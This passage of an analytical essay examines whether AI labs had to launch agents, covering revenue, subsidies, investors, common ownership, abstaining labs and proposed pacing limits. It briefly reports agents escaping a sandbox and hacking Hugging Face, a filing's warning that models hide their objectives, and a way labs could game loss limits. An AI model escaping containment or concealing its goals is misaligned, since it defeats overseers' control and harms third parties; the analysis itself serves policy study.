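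Payment is better evidence. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the previous 12 months, up from about 950 a year before. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that over 1,900 had spent at least $1 million. These customers bought models as well as agents, so the counts are upper limits on how many spent that much on agents.

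Anthropic calculated that businesses that were already customers a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. The figure excludes individual subscribers. A business that increases its spending that much after trying a product has probably found it useful, so this is stronger evidence than a count of new customers, some of whom will stop using the product.

The evidence is mixed on whether customers rely on Anthropic's products enough that losing them would hurt. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but those payments made up less than 0.1% of these customers' total expenses in the third quarter. Many customers have made no long-term commitment. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come, less than the $17 billion it had earned in the previous three months. Customers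 who keep paying when they could leave at any time must want the product, but their freedom to leave makes it harder to argue that they depend on one supplier.

Usage records show that a minority of users relied on agents more heavily. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analyzed Codex data in *The Shift to Agentic AI* and found that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave an agent at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026.

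Inside OpenAI, Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for work. Adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven, and OpenAI's staff are a poor guide to other companies because they make the product. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that OpenAI supplied every figure. A more convincing test of reliance would be what customers do when an agent breaks down for a week or doubles in price.

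### Cheap prices and hindsight

Subsidies can make demand look stronger than it is. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) describes how OpenAI celebrated the growth of its agents in July 2026. At 6 million users, it reset everyone's usage allowance and suspended the five-hour usage limit. At 7 million, it gave users a reset they could save for later, and at 8 million it reset the allowances again. The number of users grew from 6 million to 9 million in about four days.

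A new model and the launch of ChatGPT Work also contributed to that growth, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much came from the free computing. 字母榜 adds that OpenAI had not defined an "active" user and was now counting two products together. OpenAI may have counted a ChatGPT user who tried the new feature once as an agent user.

Anthropic responded within hours of the 7 million announcement by extending a promotional price and raising Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. This is good evidence that the labs compete hard for people who already use coding agents, and a reason to distrust both companies' user counts that month.

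Revenue is harder to inflate this way. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that for every dollar Anthropic spent on computing, it earned about 40 cents in early 2025, $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 in the third. That spending includes training new models, so the 40-cent figure does not prove that Anthropic was selling each answer at a loss. By mid-2026 customers were paying more than its whole computing bill, and about 80% of its revenue came from usage charges. Subsidies may still explain some of the use by subscribers, who pay a fixed price however much they run.

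Some spending is careless. Willison (2026) relays an anonymous report in Axios that one company spent half a billion dollars in a month because it forgot to limit its employees' use of Claude. That would have been about 14% of Anthropic's revenue for four weeks at the run rate it announced that May, which is a reason to doubt the story, though smaller cases of the same mistake are easy to believe.

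The larger problem with the claim that agents were inevitable is that it relies on hindsight. Labs first decided to launch agents in 2024 and early 2025, but Claude Code did not reach $1 billion until November 2025. Bloomberg reported that even Dario Amodei was surprised by how eagerly his own engineers adopted it. When OpenAI set its goal of launching a coding agent in November 2024, it had not lost any customers to Claude Code, so it could not have been responding to such losses.

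A lab can be driven by losses it expects, but evidence that it had to act would then have to come from its forecasts and internal plans at the time. Later sales show only that its fear would have been reasonable. By contrast, when OpenAI moved people and computing power to Codex in 2026, it could already see what Anthropic was earning.

### Different answers for different products

By the spring of 2026, a frontier lab that sold to programmers and businesses probably needed a good coding agent, or at least a model that other companies would choose for theirs. Competitive necessity is a plausible description of the coding market by then, but not of the first launches. It is a poor description of the market for browser agents, because consumers didn't use them much or leave ChatGPT over them.

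Demand for office agents is harder to judge. Anthropic stated in its filing that people took up Cowork faster than they had taken up Claude Code at the same stage (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Cowork benefited from Claude Code's reputation and from the many customers who already paid for Claude. At OpenAI, office workers other than programmers made up about 20% of Codex's users in June, and their numbers were growing more than three times as fast as those of programmers. But the average of less than $75 a month for business users without Claude Code suggests that most offices are not yet paying much for agents.

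User counts will become less useful on this question. Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chatbot in September 2026, and OpenAI had already put Codex inside the ChatGPT app, so a person can now go from chatting to using an agent without choosing to. Personal agents such as Muse and dots, which appeared that same month, are too new for either company's sales to show whether it needed one.

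## Investors and the story of the agent market

Customers' payments did not cover the cost of the first agents. Anthropic had revenue of only $386 million in 2024, the year it released computer use, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the company's filing to go public (Parekh, 2026). Investors paid most of the remaining cost, so their beliefs about agents may have influenced what the company built before customers had much say.

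### How a story becomes a product

The explanation based on a shared investor narrative describes a loop:

1. Investors come to expect that AI companies will make their profits from agents.
2. A company that promises agents can therefore raise money on better terms.
3. The company spends the money on agents and on the computing power to run them.
4. The launches make the expectation look sound, and investors in other labs ask when theirs will have an agent.

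The second step can matter a lot, as a hypothetical example shows. If new investors value a lab at $40 billion before investing, the lab has to give them 20% of the company to raise $10 billion. If a plan for agents persuades them that the lab is worth $90 billion, it gives up only 10%. Its founders therefore have a good reason to announce the plan even if they doubt that agents will sell.

Customers pay for what an agent does now, and many can stop paying next month, while investors pay for what they think agents will earn or what they think the next investor will pay. An investor who doubts the story of the agent market can still profit by selling to someone who believes it, so the story can last for some time even if no customers buy agents.

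Investment and demand reinforce each other. Investors' money lets a lab sell agents cheaply and build the capacity to serve more people. The resulting growth in users helps the lab raise more money, whether or not that growth was subsidized.

### Forecasts, earnings calls and agent washing

OpenAI's executives predicted a year of agents before the company had released an agent. ITPro's *OpenAI could be plotting a foray into the world of AI agents* recounts that in October 2024 the company's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, told the *Financial Times* that 2025 would be the year agentic systems "finally hit the mainstream". At OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco on October 1, Sam Altman said that "agents will work" in 2025, and the company showed a voice assistant ordering fruit by phone. OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion funding round the next day.

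Other companies were telling similar stories. Salesforce launched Agentforce in September 2024, and Microsoft announced new Copilot agents that October. In January 2025 Jensen Huang called agents a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips they run on. Andrej Karpathy was more cautious, and said in October 2025 that this would be the decade of agents, rather than the year of agents.

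Weil and Altman worked for a company that was raising money, but they also knew what it was building. An executive who knows that an agent is three months away would make the same forecast as one who only wants investors to think so. Their statements therefore fit technical readiness about as well as they fit the investor narrative.

Counts of what managers tell investors have a similar weakness. FactSet, a financial data company, searched the transcripts of S&P 500 companies' earnings calls for the term "AI" and found it in 306 companies' calls for the third quarter of 2025, the most in ten years. The search gives a company that sells AI the same weight as one that mentions it once, and it does not separate agents from chatbots or chips. The count is a poor measure of how many companies had an agent or a customer for one, though it fairly reflects how much managers wanted to talk to investors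 about AI.

Agent washing is better evidence that the story had value apart from the technology. The research firm Gartner uses this term for relabelling chatbots, assistants and older automation software as agents without adding much ability. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did. It also predicted that businesses would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Gartner sells advice on which software to buy, and it did not explain in the announcement how it arrived at the 130.

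Changing a label costs little, so companies would do it even for a small reward, and investors have rewarded such changes before. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that changed to internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. In the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares gained about 74% more than expected, and the gain was similar for those that did little business online.

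Investors and software buyers both respond to labels, so agent washing alone cannot show which group rewarded it. It also comes mainly from companies that resell or repackage AI. The frontier labs' early agents often worked badly, but they did operate browsers and write code.

### Did the money come before the sales?

If investors were paying for a story, they should have paid the most relative to sales before sales grew. Anthropic's funding rounds fit this prediction. The table compares the company's valuations with its run-rate revenue at about the same time.

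| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | About $1 billion (start of the year) | About 62 |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Over $5 billion (August) | About 37 |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | About 27 |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Over $47 billion | About 21 |
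| November 2026 | $93.5 billion | About $1.6 trillion | About $80 billion (October) | About 20 |

The last row shows the public offering, using the valuation from Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Reuters gives a ratio of about 40 because it divides the valuation by sales over the previous 12 months, which were much lower than the October rate.

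Anthropic announced the March 2025 round one week after it released Claude Code as a limited preview, so investors paid the highest price relative to sales when the company had almost no revenue from its own agents. But they may have been investing in its models in general, and a fast-growing company's price-to-sales ratio normally falls as it grows, because less of the growth is still to come. The early investors were also right, since Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone was almost a fifth of its March 2025 valuation.

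By 2026, investors could check the forecast of an agent market against actual sales, and analysts were looking closely at those sales. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, rated Anthropic that June on five criteria and gave the most weight to the quality of its revenue. Anthropic scored 9.2 out of 10 on this criterion, the highest of the five frontier companies compared.

Google can fund agents from its advertising profits, and it announced Project Mariner and Jules in December 2024, before OpenAI had launched any agent. It would probably not have moved so early if labs were building agents mainly to raise money. Google's early start is weaker evidence against the idea that a story about agents influenced its managers, because they still care about the share price, which affects their pay and their ability to recruit. Meta, which also had plenty of money, launched Muse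 almost two years after Google's announcements, so the need for outside money does not seem to predict the order of the launches at all.

### Who owns shares in several labs

Some investors own parts of more than one lab, so they could also push the labs in the same direction. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, notes that Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft, Nvidia and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, have also invested in both.

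| Investor | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $8 billion committed by November 2024; $13 billion invested by mid-2026, with up to $20 billion more to come | Up to $50 billion, announced in February 2026 |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 | About 27% of the company after its October 2025 reorganization |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion, announced in November 2025 | $30 billion, announced in February 2026 |
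| Google | $40 billion committed by mid-2026, of which $30 billion depends on milestones | – |
| MGX | Helped lead the $30 billion round of February 2026 | Joined the $6.6 billion round of October 2024 |

Shared ownership is a poor explanation for the first launches because many of these stakes came later. When OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, neither Amazon nor Nvidia had made the large OpenAI investments in the table, and Microsoft had not invested in Anthropic. Shared ownership could have affected the office and personal agents of 2026.

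An investor with stakes in two labs may also pass information between them. OpenAI seems to have worried about this in October 2024, when it reportedly asked its new investors not to fund five rivals, including Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. MGX joined OpenAI's funding round that month and one at xAI two months later. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. Such access would make imitation easier, but it is not evidence that any investor passed on a plan for an agent.

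Caution alone can explain some of the overlap among the labs' investors. An investor who is confident about AI but unsure which lab will win can buy shares in several without telling any of them what to build.

### What a common owner would want

Economists usually worry that shared owners make companies compete less. An investor who owns the same fraction of two rivals gains nothing when one takes a customer from the other, and loses its share of whatever the rivals spent competing for that customer. Managers who want to please such an investor would compete less aggressively.

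In an invented example, lab A can build an agent for $3 billion that will bring in $10 billion. An investor who owns 10% of A and nothing else gains 10% of the $7 billion profit, or $0.7 billion, and wants A to go ahead. Another investor owns 10% of A and 10% of lab B. What this investor wants depends on where the $10 billion comes from:

- If $8 billion comes from B's customers, the investor gains $0.7 billion on A and loses $0.8 billion on B, and would rather A did not build the agent.
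- If $2 billion comes from B's customers and the rest is new business, the investor gains $0.7 billion and loses $0.2 billion, and wants A to go ahead.

Investors who own stakes in several labs should therefore oppose agents when agents mostly move customers from one lab to another, and support them when they enlarge the market. The claim that competition forced labs to build agents concerns the first case. If these investors did press several labs to build agents, they probably expected a bigger market, which suggests the motive was profit rather than necessity.

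Common owners also have little reason to want six versions of the same product. They would save money if one lab specialized in coding and another in shopping, so the similarity of the labs' agents is mild evidence that common owners were not in charge.

Even in industries with much more data, economists disagree about how much common ownership matters. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) found that it had raised American air fares by 3% to 7% on the average route. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) reexamined the same industry and found no such effect.

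The cloud companies have a simpler reason to like agents, because they sell the computing power that agents use. An agent that works for an hour uses far more of it than a chatbot that answers one question. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, and that all three also resell its models. Amazon can profit from an agent as a shareholder, a supplier and a reseller. A company that sells computing power would encourage every lab to build agents, even if it owned shares in none of them.

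An investor that wants Anthropic to build something might not have the votes to insist. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the "strategic business partners" that invested in the company mostly hold non-voting shares. A trust elects a majority of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. The investor has to persuade the founders or attach conditions to the money or computing power it provides.

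### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed the document, known as an S-1, on October 26, 2026. The company had to explain to future shareholders how it would make money, and most of its explanation is about agents. Rijo quotes its description of the developer platform as a "comprehensive agentic development environment" and its name for agents that work alongside people, "Virtual Collaborators". In the filing, Anthropic also credits Claude Code with having "shifted the market's understanding of what an AI system could do". Anthropic has no plan to sell advertising, so it earns more when customers use more computing, and agents are the obvious way to increase that use.

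As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's main plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. This comes close to saying that Anthropic must pursue the plan to compete, but not that it must sell agents. Coding agents are an important tool for the plan whether or not Anthropic sells them, although the sales help pay for the research.

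The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 takes up 94 pages. The company warns that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It adds that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned "may decline", because the models have become better at hiding their objectives. The entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

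Companies fill these sections with warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Almost any prospectus would include a statement that rivals might win, so it is weak evidence of what managers believe. The warnings about autonomy are more unusual and suggest that Anthropic saw serious risks in the product it was selling and went ahead. But a company would do that whether it had no choice or thought the profits were worth the risk.

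Parekh puts Anthropic's contracts for computing power at about $800 billion, which is ten years of revenue at the October rate. To pay for that much computing, Anthropic has to sell an enormous amount of AI use, which it could hardly do without agents. By late 2026 it would have found it very hard to leave the agent market, even if every rival had left first. But Anthropic created this necessity itself, with the help of investors who believed in the market, so the commitments cannot explain why it launched agents in 2024.

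Investors will not always push for more ambitious agents. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations had cut back on Claude Code because of its cost, and predicts that shareholders will lead Anthropic to make it cheaper rather than more capable. In its S-1, Anthropic does advertise that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40%, but pressure from OpenAI would have led it to make the same claim.

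### The fall in software shares in early 2026

At the end of January 2026, Anthropic added plug-ins to Claude Cowork for legal work and other office jobs. On February 3, investors sold shares in companies that provide software and data to professionals. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell about 16%, and Bloomberg put the total losses across software, financial services and asset management at about $285 billion.

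The plug-ins were a few days old, so customers could not have canceled many subscriptions because of them. Investors were acting on a story about what agents would do, which supports the first step of the loop. The fall also gave every software company a reason to announce its own agent, to convince shareholders that it would be among the winners. Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork five weeks later, but it also faced competition for office customers, so the timing does not show which pressure mattered more.

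Share price moves over a few days are only rough evidence of what caused them. Software shares had already been falling for months, and companies were reporting their earnings that week. Taboga faced the same problem when he studied how markets reacted to two Chinese models. Shares of Zhipu, the company behind AutoGLM, fell 35.1% between July 15 and July 17, 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. But chip shares were also being repriced, the US–Iran war was escalating again and it was earnings season, so he does not treat such falls as estimates of a release's effect.

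### Do launches slow when investors lose heart?

If launches depend on investors' optimism, there should be fewer of them after investors become pessimistic. An early test was in January 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek's cheap R1 model made investors doubt how much computing AI would need. Nvidia's shares fell 17% between January 24 and January 27. Anthropic released Claude Code four weeks later, and Manus and Amazon's Nova Act came out in March. The scare was too brief to test the idea well, since a company does not cancel a nearly finished product because of one bad week.

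Market conditions worsened in the fall of 2026. Companies that build data centers and other AI infrastructure began postponing their stock market listings in September, as interest rates rose and investors questioned whether AI spending could last, according to KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5% on November 5. OpenAI postponed its own listing, probably until 2027, according to *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026).

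Launches did not slow at first. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all announced personal agents in September and October, when nervous issuers were already postponing listings. But the labs had decided to build those products when the market was better, so the launches are weak evidence of how labs respond to a bad one.

The period since the sharp falls of November is too short to settle the matter. The 24 well-known launches between October 2024 and October 2026 came about 31 days apart on average. If launches continued at random at that rate, a 30-day period without any would occur about 38% of the time. A period of roughly three months without any would occur about 5% of the time, which would make chance an unlikely explanation. If a lab canceled an agent in November, the resulting gap might also not be visible until the spring of 2027.

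Funding has not really become scarcer for Anthropic either. It raised $93.5 billion in the middle of the sell-off, in the largest listing on record. Its shares fell about 10% on their second day of trading, to $87.28, still above the $83 offer price. It already had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year. Anthropic could keep building agents for quite a long time after investors lost interest in them.

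If OpenAI has to wait for public investors' money in 2027, it will be a better test of how much agents depend on investors. A shortage of money might not reduce its work on every kind of agent. When it prepared for a listing in the spring of 2026, it cut Sora and moved people to Codex, which businesses were paying for. If investors' enthusiasm was sustaining the weaker products, the labs should cut free and little-used consumer agents first and keep selling coding agents. If they drop both, coding agents depended on investors more than their sales suggest.

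## Companies that held back, and what common rules could change

The best test of whether AI labs need agents to compete is a lab that stays out of them, because only a company without an agent can find out what it loses by not having one.

A company's survival without selling an agent would count against necessity only if the company chose not to sell one, rather than being behind and unable to build it. The company must also have stayed out long enough for customers to leave, and it must compete with labs that sell agents, since a company in an unrelated business wouldn't be expected to need one. OpenAI's delay of Operator was too short to count, lasting a few months at most.

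### Four organizations without an agent to sell

Apple, DeepSeek, Safe Superintelligence and LawZero are the best-known candidates.

| Organization | What it did | What shielded it | Apparent cost of holding back | Still holding back in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Promised in 2024 that Siri would act across apps, then postponed it | Sales of phones and other devices | Embarrassment, and reliance on Google's models | No, an upgraded Siri is in preview |
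| DeepSeek | Released open models and a free chatbot, and left agents to others | Its founder's hedge fund | Hard to find; it lost its lead in China to another chatbot | Only partly, since it has released a harness |
| Safe Superintelligence | Research only | Investors who agreed to wait | No revenue | Yes, as far as is publicly known |
| LawZero | Research on AI that has no goals of its own | Donations and non-profit status | Very small scale | Yes |

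Apple is a poor example of restraint, because it wanted an agent and couldn't make a good one. In June 2024, four months before Anthropic released computer use, Apple announced that Siri would soon carry out tasks across a user's apps. It postponed this in March 2025, and 字母榜 reports that the delays continued until 2026, when Apple released a major upgrade that was still only a preview in October.

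Postponing the upgrade hardly hurt Apple's sales. iPhone revenue rose about 4%, to roughly $210 billion, in that fiscal year. But customers who wanted an agent did not have to switch phones, because ChatGPT and Claude both run on iPhones. Other companies' agents make the iPhone more useful, whereas they compete directly with OpenAI's main product.

DeepSeek comes closer to meeting the conditions. Its R1 model was near the frontier in January 2025, and the company concentrated on models instead of building a rival to Operator. Founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded the company. Liang told an interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the American ban on exports of advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem. By August 2025, ByteDance's Doubao had overtaken DeepSeek as China's most popular chatbot, with about 157 million monthly users to DeepSeek's 143 million,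 according to the research firm QuestMobile. Doubao was also a chatbot, so this is weak evidence that users were leaving to find an agent.

DeepSeek did not hold back for long, however. It described the model it released that August as its first step toward the agent era, and it developed one of the three open-source harnesses that Dai compared in 2026. Other developers could build agents on its open models from the start, so DeepSeek had not really stayed out of the agent business.

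Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 investors had given it about $3 billion and valued it at $32 billion, although it had nothing to sell. They could have invested in labs with agents instead, so this is decent evidence that a lab did not need an agent to raise money. But they were backing an even more ambitious goal, proposed by one of the most famous researchers in the field, and most founders could not have got those terms.

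Sutskever has argued that having no products is partly an advantage, because his rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers. He has also said his company might release something sooner than it first planned. Its co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta in 2025, but Meta was also hiring from labs with successful products, so his departure is weak evidence that staff leave a lab because it has no agent.

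LawZero is the only one of the four that objects to agents on principle. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded it in June 2025 with about $30 million in donations. It is working on what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. The system could make agents safer without replacing them. An operator could use it to estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is above, say, 1%.

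LawZero does not train frontier models and has no customers to lose, so its survival is consistent with all of the explanations. Its size is more informative, since Anthropic raised about 3,000 times as much in its public offering as LawZero had at its launch. People can work on alternatives to agents without selling agents, but so far they have done so only on a tiny scale.

None of the four is a frontier lab that sold models to businesses, could have sold them an agent, and refused for two years. If competition puts pressure only on labs that depend on such sales, the survival of these four doesn't show whether those labs had a choice. The cases do narrow the claim that agents were inevitable, because a lab backed by a hedge fund, donors or very patient investors could wait. The pressure to sell agents therefore depends on whose money a lab needs.

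### Anthropic without images or video

Anthropic is a better test of whether labs have to match one another's products. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies released AI video generators, but Anthropic did not. Someone could have argued from those launches that video generators were unavoidable, just as people now argue from the agent launches that agents were.

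As of March 2026, Anthropic had deliberately avoided image and video generation and had made far fewer product bets than OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*. OpenAI dropped its video app, Sora, that month. Anthropic's run-rate revenue more than quadrupled between March and October.

Matching rivals also has drawbacks. Altman had compared OpenAI's many projects to "betting on a series of startups". Current and former employees said the company moved computing power between teams at short notice and had a strategy that was hard to follow. The Sora team was part of the research department although it ran one of OpenAI's most prominent products.

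Anthropic almost certainly had the money and the researchers to build a video generator, and it has gone without one long enough for any harm to show. But its customers are mostly programmers and businesses, who can buy video elsewhere and keep using Claude. A programmer who uses a coding agent all day is much more likely to leave a lab that doesn't have one. So Anthropic's success shows that a lab doesn't have to offer everything its rivals do, but not that it can do without a coding agent.

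It also shows that a product can turn out to be optional even when nearly every lab launches it. Few consumers used browser agents, which in this respect look more like video generators than like Claude Code. A lab could probably have skipped them without losing much.

### Whether a lab can slow down alone

Even if no lab could go without a coding agent while its rivals had one, a rule that bound them all might have removed that pressure. Staff at the labs made a similar argument in 2026, though about AI development in general rather than agent products.

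On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers listed by Fortune (2026) include Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Sutskever also signed, according to Willison, so even the head of a lab with no products to defend was worried about the pressure. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder pointed out that they wanted the ability to slow development and did not call for a pause.

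News reports made the statement sound stronger than it was. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes the signers as writing that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported this as an acknowledgment that no lab can afford to slow down alone. Competitive pressure means that a lab would lose something by slowing down, but the loss might be large or small, and it makes keeping pace necessary only if no lab could reasonably accept it.

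Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but the statement fits an assurance game equally well. In an assurance game, the labs would need a way to check on one another, but not penalties.

Labs slowed down on their own in 2026, though not by much. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", according to its own account, quoted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

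On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic evidently thought it could withstand the loss of customers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a company with no new models would lose 87% of its share in a year, which works out to about a fifth in six weeks if it loses the same proportion of its remaining share each week. That estimate comes from developers who can switch very easily, and a lab could win some of them back with its next release.

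Amodei also committed Anthropic to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which is four to six times as long. The gap roughly measures how much competition constrains a lab that wants to be careful. In Gan's model, too, one lab acting alone achieves far less than a common rule does.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. A few hours of trading are not enough to show what investors thought of the delay, but investors did not treat it as a disaster.

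The labs also have reasons to exaggerate the pressure. A company can deflect some of the blame for its own speed onto its rivals, and it risks little by calling for an international agreement while nobody expects one soon. Altman says OpenAI helped shape the wording of the July statement, so it was not simply a protest by worried employees. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to do the opposite of what they call for in public. Axios reports that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

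### Proposals for common limits

OpenAI's leaders had asked for common rules before the July statement. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called the incentives created by commercial and national competition "hard to escape". They wanted an international organization that could, among other things, slow frontier development when needed.

On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, made a more definite proposal. Labs would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. As Constantin observes, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

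The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this number, called the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 corresponds to a loss of about 2.08, and halving the perplexity to 4 lowers the loss by about 0.69. The proposal uses the loss at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards.

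Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details.

- Loss does not register progress from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
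- Labs could cheat almost for free, by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
- A limit on pretraining alone would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track models' ability after all their training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

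His first and third objections matter a great deal for agents, because labs train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The first cloud version of Codex ran on a version of o3, which a limit on loss would have allowed. If labs had adopted such a limit in 2024, they could still have launched coding agents, and would have had an extra reason to work on them.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit of this kind. Among open models that reason before answering, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the frontier labs, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a year's progress would take nearly two years. That may overstate the delay, since labs that could no longer improve pretraining would work harder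 on everything else. Agents would have improved more slowly, but the limit would not have stopped labs from releasing them.

A rule with that aim would have to cover the product. For example, a law could ban companies from selling software that takes more than a few actions without a person's approval. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic proposed anything like this.

### Necessary only while there are no rules

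The staff's argument supports conditional necessity, the claim that a lab has to keep up as long as no common rule holds its rivals back. A shop may have to open on Sundays because the shop across the street does, but if the law closes both, neither loses customers to the other. Likewise, anyone who says the labs would slow down if they could all do it together is denying that their present speed is inevitable.

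In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts part of this argument. He writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and he proposes a law with speed limits. But he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Only the claim that a pause is infeasible bears on inevitability, because a pause could be undesirable and still possible.

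People who think rules would fail most often point to rivals abroad. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in 2026, according to Axios. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, agrees that slowing down at home is not enough, because making superintelligence safe would take many years and America's lead over China is much shorter. But he thinks the United States should still pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China refused, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

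This dispute is about superintelligence. Foreign rivals are less of a problem for a rule about selling agents, because a country can ban sales by foreign companies as well as its own, and a Chinese agent sold only in China takes no American customers from Anthropic. But a government that believed agents made its economy more productive would hesitate to give them up if other countries kept them. Labs could also keep using coding agents in their own research, so a sales ban might do little to slow the race that worries Lifland.

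Open models are a more serious obstacle to common rules. Anyone can download a capable model's weights and run them with free software that lets the model act as an agent. Even if a law stopped OpenAI from putting an agent in ChatGPT, governments could not recall the model files already on millions of computers.

The effect of a common rule would have depended on when it began. Anthropic released computer use about nine months before Moonshot and Zhipu released their open models for agents. During those months, a rule aimed at a handful of companies might have covered most of the agents worth using. Open models might also have arrived later if their developers had been unable to learn from the frontier labs' agents.

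Enforcement would have been awkward even then. Staufer and colleagues counted a system as an agent only if it made at least three tool calls on its own. If a law used the same threshold, a company could avoid it by selling a product that stops after two calls and asks the user to press a button. A broader definition would cover search engines and spreadsheet macros.

It is also doubtful that any legislature would have passed such a rule in time. On September 29, 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for severe dangers and be able to shut them down. Anthropic released computer use 23 days later. Since even a bill that let companies keep selling their models failed, a ban on a whole type of product had very little chance. A licensing scheme that delayed agents by a year or two is easier to imagine, and a delay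 past the end of 2026 would have refuted the claim of inevitability.

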